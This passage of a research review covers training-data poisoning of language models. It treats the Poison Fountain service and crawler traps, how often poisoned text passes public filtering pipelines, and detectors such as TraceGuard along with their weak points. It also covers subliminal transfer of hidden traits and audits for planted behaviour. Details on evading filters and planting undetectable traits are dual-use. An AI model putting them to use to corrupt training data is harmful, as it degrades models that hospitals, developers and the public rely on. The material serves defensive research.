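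- About 260,000 planted tokens, or 0.01%, raised the preference of the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points. About 280,000 tokens, or 0.001%, raised that of the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points.
- About 2.6 million tokens, or 0.1%, gave the smaller model a rise of 18.6 points. About 2.8 million, or 0.01%, gave the larger one a rise of 17.6 points.

In both comparisons, the share of planted text differed by a factor of ten but the effect was about the same, so the number of planted documents seems to predict the effect better here too. The evidence is weaker than for backdoors because model size also changed, and because few clean web pages are likely to compare Citroën with Renault for comfort on rough roads.

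Before fine-tuning, the format of the planted text mattered little. Passages laid out as chats, questions and answers, or plain text all raised the preference by 17 to 21 points at the 0.1% dose. After fine-tuning, the plain version had no measurable effect on the two largest models. It would also be the hardest version to detect with a filter, since it had no labels to search for.

### Poison Fountain and its supporters

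The comments in HalfLife were simulated, but some people are already trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty code and text for AI crawlers. Website owners who take part forward crawlers' requests to the service, which produces new material each time.

Futurism reported the launch in January 2026, drawing on an interview in The Register, a technology news site. One of the project's members told The Register that they work for major US AI companies, which is hard to check because the members are anonymous. The project's website, citing the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, states that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species" and that the members want to damage AI systems in response. They argue that regulation alone can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and the member who spoke to The Register called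 the project a weapon. *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’* ("We will poison your models"), a report in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, adds that they want to expose an "Achilles heel", the possibility of spoiling a model with a fairly small amount of bad data.

Other supporters of data poisoning care more about how companies obtained their training data. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) places poisoning in a tradition of collective action against injustice that includes the Montgomery bus boycott and workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

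Critics object that the damage would spread beyond the intended target. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* accepts that artists and authors have real grievances, but warns that hospitals, banks and government agencies often use models trained on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Those models could be easier to poison than the famous chatbots. 24sata raises ethical and legal questions about deliberate sabotage, and argues that it could hurt anyone who relies on search and automatic summaries.

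The movement to poison training data seems small. *Anti-AI in the Wild* examined 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or discussed a specific action against AI. Only 4.6% of those involved data poisoning, not counting tools that alter images. The developer of Poison Fountain had written more than half of the posts in its forum.

Crawler traps, or tarpits, are meant mainly to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth with an endless maze of linked pages. The researchers ran one of them, Iocaine, on their own computers beside an ordinary test site with the same page size and number of links per page. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests, but it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit in the trap when they stopped it at 1,500. Such a tool spoils a model at most as a side effect, but its pages can enter a corpus in the same way as Poison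 Fountain's.

### Defective code that passes the filters

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three people read a sample of 322, looking for false facts, broken logic, software functions that don't exist and real functions used wrongly. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had two branches swapped, so it discarded a value it should have saved. A sports report named a baseball team that doesn't exist.

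The researchers rebuilt the filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to see what a filter would do with the code. The pipeline removes near-copies, machine-generated files and files with an unusual layout.

| Code | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered files from GitHub | 95.0% |
| The Stack, an already filtered collection | 95.3% |

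The filter made almost no difference to the quality of the poison either. After filtering, 65.2% of the audited code documents were defective. Nearly all of the code was syntactically valid, and the filter's rules don't measure whether a program does what it should. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it gives no defect rate for ordinary code, which also has bugs. StarCoder2's developers took their code from public repositories, not web pages, so the test shows what would happen if somebody uploaded the poison to those repositories.

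### Text results by pipeline

Results for text varied much more. The researchers ran each collection through their own versions of three web-text pipelines. Nepenthes, another crawler trap, generates its text with a Markov chain.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Nepenthes, trained on books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
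| Nepenthes, trained on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Text from FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

A pipeline can remove most poisoned text without recognising it as poison. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation. The DataComp-LM pipeline removed nearly all of Poison Fountain's text, but it also removed nearly all the real documentation. One heuristic rule accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain removals, and it removed real documentation even more often. The pipeline also kept a slightly larger share of Nepenthes' nonsense than of FineWeb's already filtered pages.

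The defects themselves seem not to have affected which documents FineWeb's pipeline kept. It kept 27 of the 158 text documents that the annotators had read, and 23 of those 27 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. With so few documents, the rise could be chance.

Learned scores did no better than rules. When the researchers applied DataComp-LM's quality classifier directly, it scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages from the crawl. A perplexity filter would also favour the poison, which had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's text.

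One blogger's home-made trap got through far more often than Nepenthes or Iocaine. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1% of the copies found in Common Crawl, and C4's kept 63.6%. To find out why, the researchers rebuilt the trap's page layout, filled the pages with generated text and changed one formatting property at a time. FineWeb's pipeline kept 16.4% of the pages in one version and 91.9% in another that differed only in a trivial formatting detail, although the text was equally meaningless in both. DataComp-LM's pipeline kept neither version.

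The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks known to work on models, pairing each poisoned document with its clean original. The filters let the poisoned versions through about as often as the clean ones. Pass rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions passed more often.

All of these figures come from public pipelines that researchers could run. AI companies may use different crawlers, extraction tools and filters, so the rates in their private pipelines could be higher or lower. Graf and colleagues tested only the Dolma 3 pipeline. They expect developers of models for less widely used languages to be more exposed, because less text is available in those languages and an attacker can supply a large share of it with fewer planted documents.

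### What reached Common Crawl and FineWeb

*Anti-AI in the Wild* also reports on planted text that real crawlers had collected. The researchers found eight web addresses that Reddit users had identified as sources of generated text, then searched Common Crawl's six archives from January to June 2026 and read every stored page. Three of the addresses had supplied generated material:

| Source | Stored copies | Different documents |
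|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| The blogger's trap | 179 | 55 |

Two websites run by Iocaine's developer had contributed another 4,353 documents. The researchers counted these separately because nobody had disclosed the sites in the Reddit posts. All of these sources belong to the tools' developers, so the search found no case of an independent website owner getting poison into Common Crawl. The eight addresses included one independent Poison Fountain site, but the archive had no record of it.

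Fourteen documents is a tiny amount in an archive that adds billions of pages a month, but the count covers only one known address. Website owners who forward crawlers to Poison Fountain serve its output under their own addresses, and searching for its text doesn't help because the service generates new text each time. Each defect that the annotators confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. This makes the poison hard to trace, but may also make it less effective. In the backdoor experiments, a model needed to see the same trigger in well over 100 documents, so a model is unlikely to learn an invented function name that appears once. Many different errors might still make a model's code worse overall, but nobody has tested this with Poison Fountain's output.

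Pages in a web archive do not necessarily enter a training set, so the researchers also checked FineWeb. Because its sources ended in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, they looked for output from Nepenthes, which is older. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of the four crawls that contained Nepenthes pages, and found one page of its output. The time recorded for that page matched the Common Crawl copy to the second, so it came from the same visit by the crawler. The two crawls held 36 Nepenthes pages, and the researchers' version of FineWeb's pipeline keeps 3.0% of such pages, so they would have expected about one to remain.

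This is direct evidence that the output of an anti-AI tool can reach a training set that developers use. It doesn't show harm, because the researchers didn't train a model on any of the material. In the junk experiments, large models tolerated far more meaningless text than this.

### Separating comments from the page

Graf and colleagues suggest four changes that could keep planted comments out, three to the pipeline and one to websites. They didn't test any of them.

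*Comment-aware extraction* would treat visitors' comments differently from the article above them. The simplest version would try to remove all comments. If it caught nine in ten, the second factor in HalfLife would fall from 71.9% to about 7%, and the chance of inclusion to 0.013%. But it would also remove forum answers, which include some of the best explanations on the web, and DataComp-LM's most successful classifier learned partly from Reddit posts. A less strict version would keep comments that pass a separate check for quality or age.

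*Source-based weighting* would flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or include them less often. The researchers put these pages at less than 1% of the crawl, so a developer would lose little text. Even a rule against repeating such pages when they score well would help. The rule wouldn't stop an attacker who registers accounts.

*Snapshot comparison* would check for changes between copies of the same page from different dates. If an article about pruning roses is unchanged since March but has three new comments in June, the pipeline could treat those comments as riskier. This would produce many false positives, because honest readers also leave new comments. It also wouldn't work on the first copy of a page, which has no earlier copy to compare against. Olmo 3's deduplication keeps the most recent of several near-copies, which could be the one with the planted comment, so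 the comparison would have to run before deduplication.

*Site moderation* would lower the first factor. Owners could require accounts, limit how fast people post, or use tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress runs most of the pages with comments, so making its default settings safer could protect many sites at once. AI developers can't impose these measures, but site owners already have reasons to want less spam.

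None of this would do much against Poison Fountain, because the website's owner participates willingly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* recommends that developers watch the forums where people announce such sources, and check whether the code and facts in a document are correct. Watching forums takes little effort but misses anyone who doesn't announce their source.

The second is much harder. Poison Fountain's Python code refers to nonexistent parts of the standard library about as often as real code does, at rates of 3.4% and 3.8% respectively. A simple detector that compared names in code with a list of known ones wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names. The researchers also gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators agreed with one another at 0.92, while the best model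 agreed with them at 0.57.

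## Detectors built for poisoned training data, 2025 to 2026

Public curation pipelines remove a fair amount of planted text, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the planting. Other methods are designed to detect poison. Each looks for a side effect of an attack, such as odd wording or an unusually strong influence on the model, and misses attacks that lack it.

### Odd wording

A perplexity detector drops text to which a language model assigns low probability. It is suited to attacks that leave gibberish in the data, such as the random tokens in the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. It also takes little compute, because a small model only has to score each document once.

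Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested perplexity scoring on persuasive text. They studied programs that search the web and write a report from what they find. They used GPT-2 to score 300 snippets of user posts with a short planted recommendation added and 300 ordinary snippets of the same length. The planted snippets had lower perplexity, averaging 3.29 compared with 3.51 for the ordinary ones (these figures appear to be logarithms).

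The usual detector treats high perplexity as suspicious. It would rank a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random ordinary one only about a third of the time, so it would tend to delete ordinary posts and keep the advertising. Treating low perplexity as suspicious instead would not help much, because it would rank only 67.5% of such pairs correctly, which is not far above chance, and would remove good writing.

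These were search results rather than training data, and a snippet of about 25 words gives a detector less text to analyze than a full page. But Poison Fountain's text also had lower perplexity than FineWeb's, so training corpora probably have the same problem.

Another detector compares word counts with those in a reference set. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, describe a version that computes, for each word,

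ratio = count in the suspect data ÷ count in the reference set

Suppose the suspect data and the reference set each have a million words. "Recipe" occurs 300 times in the suspect data and 280 times in the reference set, a ratio of 1.07. A made-up trigger occurs 250 times in the suspect data and never in the reference set. The detector treats that zero as a one, so the ratio is 250, and it flags every example containing the trigger as suspicious.

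Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would remove 5% of a separate clean dataset. They report that word counts and judge models both stop standard poisoning attacks, many of which use strange strings or openly harmful instructions. Counting words takes very little compute, but the developer needs a clean reference set of similar material. On the web, the name of a new medicine could have as high a ratio as a trigger, and the detector would miss an attack that uses only common words.

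### Outliers and judges

Embedding detectors flag examples whose embeddings are far from the rest or form a suspicious group. Draganov and colleagues applied activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE to embeddings from a ready-made sentence model, which avoids training a network on the suspect data first. But these older methods relied on that training to make the attacker's mark stand out, so a ready-made model may give poisoned and clean examples similar embeddings.

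A judge model reads the examples and flags suspicious ones, so it can detect a strange instruction written in common words. In one version that Draganov and colleagues tested, a small GPT-5.1 model reads 1,000 examples, lists suspicious themes, and removes every example that matches one. This can miss rare poison. If 250 of a million examples were poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one only about 22% of the time.

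Judges also take a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking every page the web-searching programs retrieve would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls. In *Olmo 3*, 9.7 billion web documents were left after deduplication, and each would need its own call. A developer could train a classifier that uses less compute, but Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and ordinary posts to train it on, and that it would always lag behind new attacks.

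*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on image-text data poisoned by 19 published attacks. One filter drops pairs whose image and caption match poorly, as LAION's filter did. Another measures how densely other examples surround each one in embedding space. A third uses vision-language models to judge whether the text is consistent with the image. The table gives the share of poison each filter removed, with the share of clean data removed in brackets.

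| Attack | Caption match | Embedding density | Judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% (4.6%) | 4.8% (5.0%) | 98.4% (31.0%) |
| Shadowcast | 0% (5.2%) | 50.0% (5.0%) | 14.0% (23.4%) |
| Mean of all 19 | 36.5% (4.6%) | 7.4% (3.8%) | 46.9% (23.0%) |

The patch backdoor pairs marked pictures with false captions, so a filter that checks captions catches nearly all of these pairs. The same filter catches none of Shadowcast's pairs, because their captions plausibly match the pictures. The density filter did no better on the patch backdoor than deleting examples at random.

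### Influence on the model

Influence estimates measure how far an example pushes a model toward a particular behaviour. They use gradients, which list how quickly a loss changes as each weight changes. Let g_target be the gradient for a test of the behaviour, g_example the gradient for a training example, and η the learning rate. One training step on the example then gives

change in target loss ≈ −η × (g_target · g_example)

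Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the target gradient is (2, −1). An example with gradient (1, −1) has a dot product of 3 with the target gradient, so a training step on it lowers the target loss by about 0.3 and teaches the behaviour. An example with gradient (−1, 2) has a dot product of −4, so a step on it raises the target loss by about 0.4.

The estimate could catch fluently written poison because it depends on an example's effect, not its wording. But the defender has to know which behaviour to test for, and computing a gradient for every example takes about as much computation as a pass of training. The strongest-feature method of Khaddaj and colleagues needs no target behaviour, but it takes far more computation. When Li and colleagues used gradients to check their own method, they limited the computation by sampling at most 512 clean and 512 poisoned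 examples per attack.

### TraceGuard, step by step

TraceGuard, which Li and colleagues released in September 2026, looks for signs of influence without training the model. Its reasoning starts from what a successful attack has to do. If ε is the poisoned share of the data,

rise in the target behaviour = ε × (total contribution of the shared patterns) + remainder

A shared pattern might be a trigger or a false link between two concepts. If ε halves, the patterns must contribute twice as much to have the same effect, unless the remainder makes up the difference. An attacker can make each example look normal, but removing the patterns' combined influence would weaken the attack. Li and colleagues expected this influence to show up in relations between examples, though the formula does not guarantee that it will.

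A ready-made CLIP model first converts every image and text to a vector, and the program finds the ten most similar images and ten most similar texts for each example. It then computes six features:

| Feature | What looks suspicious |
|---|---|
| Support among similar images | Their texts differ from this one |
| Support among similar texts | Their images differ from this one |
| Neighbour disagreement | Following image neighbours and then text neighbours leads to different examples from the reverse order |
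| Support gap | The example is close to its neighbours in one medium but much less so in the other |
| Phrase frequency | One of its phrases recurs across the dataset |
| Erasure gain | Deleting a phrase makes the text fit those of similar images better |

For example, pictures of dogs, cars and cakes might all have captions containing the same odd phrase. The phrase makes the captions resemble one another even though the pictures differ, and deleting it would make each caption more like the captions of similar pictures.

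The features have different scales, so TraceGuard compares rankings instead of raw values:

1. *Rank.* It builds five rankings. One combines the two support features, one uses neighbour disagreement alone, and one uses each example's most suspicious position on any of the six features. The other two pair erasure gain with phrase frequency and with the support gap, and use whichever position is more suspicious.
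2. *Count agreement.* Each example gets a count from 0 to 5, the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%.
3. *Choose an order.* The program picks the ranking whose top examples most often have high counts.
4. *Choose an amount.* It tries eleven shares of the data, from 1% to 70%. For each share p, it computes the contrast c, the mean count inside the top group minus the mean count outside. It selects the share with the largest p × (c − 2), considering only shares where c is at least 1.
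5. *Refine.* If an uncommon phrase recurs in the selected group, the program forms another group from all the examples that contain it. If there is no such phrase, it looks for a sharp drop in a feature's values just below the top. It removes the group with the strongest contrast.

The next table illustrates the fourth step with invented counts. Each of the five rankings contributes its top 10% of examples, so the mean count over the whole dataset is always 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

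| Share p | Mean count inside | Mean count outside | Contrast c | p × (c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 0.46 | 4.34 | 0.023 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.29 | 4.21 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.63 | −0.075 |

TraceGuard would start with the top 5% of examples, because a larger group would include many on which the rankings disagree. The defender doesn't have to supply a poison rate, which earlier detectors such as spectral signatures required.

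### TraceGuard's results and errors

Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. Results were similar at different training stages:

| Training stage | Attacks | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text pretraining and retrieval | 8 | 98.7% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning of vision-language models | 9 | 97.9% | 6.3% |
| Image-only attacks, with captions added | 2 | 100% | 5.0% |

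The attack measure was 1% or less in 13 of the 19 cases after retraining on the filtered data. For the BadCLIP++ attack, the success rate was 4.2%, compared with 88.8% when the same number of examples were removed at random.

High recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned examples from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.6%. Removing poison can also lower performance on the ordinary task. For an attack called MP-Nav, deleting all the poison and no clean data lowered that performance from 88% to 70%, so the poisoned examples had evidently also taught the model something useful.

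TraceGuard can't classify a dataset as clean. If no share of the data gives enough contrast, the rules start with the smallest share, 1%. In tests on data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples in single-source datasets and 20% of those in a mixture of four sources. It removed 41% of the examples from one source in the mixture and 6% from another. Web data also comes from many sources, so the filter could remove a lot of unusual but unpoisoned material.

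It is also unreliable when conditions change. In tests that varied the amount of poison, it removed 10% of the data but caught none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four poisoning rates below 5%. Low poisoning rates alone can't explain this, because the published figures imply a rate of only about 0.3% in the main test, where it caught all the poison. It also caught all the BadCLIP++ poison with one alternative CLIP model, but only 1% with another.

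Li and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew how the filter worked. For two attacks, the changes that best hid the poison also made the attack much weaker. For a third, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 13%, but the attack remained effective. The original argument that an attacker must give up some influence to hide therefore holds at best as a tendency.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

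A filter that reads content can catch a problem only if the text shows some sign of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output on an unrelated subject. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) closely followed their method in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a preference for a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept 30,000 lists containing only whole numbers below 1,000 and fine-tuned another copy, the student, on them. When asked about animals, the student reliably named that animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

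According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues searched the teachers' output for the trait using language models as judges and other kinds of data analysis, but none of these methods found it. A developer who trains on model-written text could pass on a trait by accident.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student with the same starting weights. In outline, a sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the subject. The reason is easiest to see if outputs change in proportion to the weights. Let Δ be the teacher's change from the shared starting weights, and let J describe how the outputs respond to each weight. The student's outputs then differ from the teacher's by JΔ, and a small step to reduce the squared difference satisfies

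(student's step) · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Suppose the preference for owls changed two of the teacher's weights by Δ = (3, 1), and the numbers depend equally on both weights, so J = (1, 1). The difference in outputs is then JΔ = 3 + 1 = 4. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each of the student's weights rises by 0.4. Both move closer to the teacher's, although the training data contained only numbers. If the student had started from different weights, much of the difference in outputs would have come from the different starting weights and not from the trait.

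*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only near the shared starting point, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep moving toward the teacher over a full training run, especially if the teacher has changed a lot.

Most experiments suggest that traits pass more readily from teacher to student when both come from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model scored above the 26.6% of a control student but far below the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models under some conditions, so using a different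 model for the student is not a complete defence.

### Later explanations

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers carry meaning that people overlook. For instance, a model that favors cats might write more nines because cats supposedly have nine lives. The researchers added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it made the effect 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. They concluded that accidental connections in the weights play a key role, though not necessarily the only one.

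This could explain why the effect disappeared when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers. A developer could therefore use shuffling to disrupt some hidden signals without detecting them, but it would ruin most useful text.

Two other papers connect the effect to low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports the effect only under low-rank training. According to this paper, the student learns to add a fixed direction to its internal activations, and that direction carries the teacher's bias.

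If this holds generally, subliminal learning is a smaller concern for pretraining, where developers normally train all the weights. But these results come from open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how that service works.

Even when no single list looks odd, the whole dataset may differ from an ordinary one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teachers' first numbers became less varied during the same stretch of pretraining in which transfer improved. Hadley and Gultepe found another possible sign. When they biased the teacher by adding a direction to its activations, the average gradient of its output correlated with that direction. An auditor could compute this gradient before fine-tuning, but would need the original model.

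### From fine-tuning sets to pretraining corpora

Draganov and colleagues found poison that survived all eleven dataset-level defences they tested on fine-tuning data. Their dataset had 52,000 examples, few enough for a judge model to read every one. Similar datasets were also available for comparison, and these are much harder to get for a web crawl.

TraceGuard's pretraining results also come from small datasets, mostly of 100,000 image-text pairs. TraceGuard took roughly three to four hours to process the largest dataset in its timing tests, which had about 592,000 examples, on a machine with six H100 processors. LAION-5B is nearly 10,000 times as large, so the same machine would need about four years if the time grew in proportion. A developer could divide the work among many machines, but each would still have to compare its examples with the rest of the collection.

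Losing clean examples matters less in pretraining than in fine-tuning, where the data may be answers that experts wrote by hand. The harder problem in pretraining is that poison is rare, and 250 documents in a billion is far below any rate in TraceGuard's tests.

### Records of origin and model audits

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining checks on the data with records of its origin and audits of the trained model. Records of origin can distinguish texts that look the same to a filter. Two identical posts praising a car get the same score from any filter that reads only the words, but a record might show that one came from a long-standing member and the other from an account that posted 300 similar comments in a day. For model-written data, a record could show that the text came from a model related to the one being trained, which is not apparent from the numbers in a subliminal dataset.

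Provenance records are limited to what the collector saved. Common Crawl keeps a page's address and the date of the visit, but usually can't establish who wrote a comment on the page. An integrity hash doesn't identify the author either. A reliable source can also pass on poisoned data unknowingly.

A model audit tests what the model learned, so it can reveal a planted preference even if every training example looked harmless. Draganov and colleagues used three kinds:

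- *Direct questions.* The auditor asks about the model's preferences.
- *Prefilled answers.* The auditor writes the first words of a revealing answer and lets the model finish it. This needs access that developers of closed models may not give.
- *Automated interviews.* One language model questions the suspect model at length, and another judges the conversation.

These audits sometimes showed that an attack had taken place, but they did worse on models with a backdoor. The wording of a test can matter even without a planted trigger. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student model to prefer wolves, and it mentioned them in 50% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in only 13%, close to the 9% measured without the fine-tuning, so an auditor who used the empty prompt could easily have missed the preference.

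Other audits examine the model's internals. Hadley and Gultepe cite Minder and colleagues (2026), who could reveal the planted behaviour by comparing a model's activations before and after subliminal training. This method requires access to both versions of the model.

An audit also comes after the developer has paid for training, and it doesn't identify which examples caused the behaviour. If the developer kept records of where the data came from, it could remove suspect sources one at a time and retrain to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is affordable for a fine-tuning run but rarely for pretraining.
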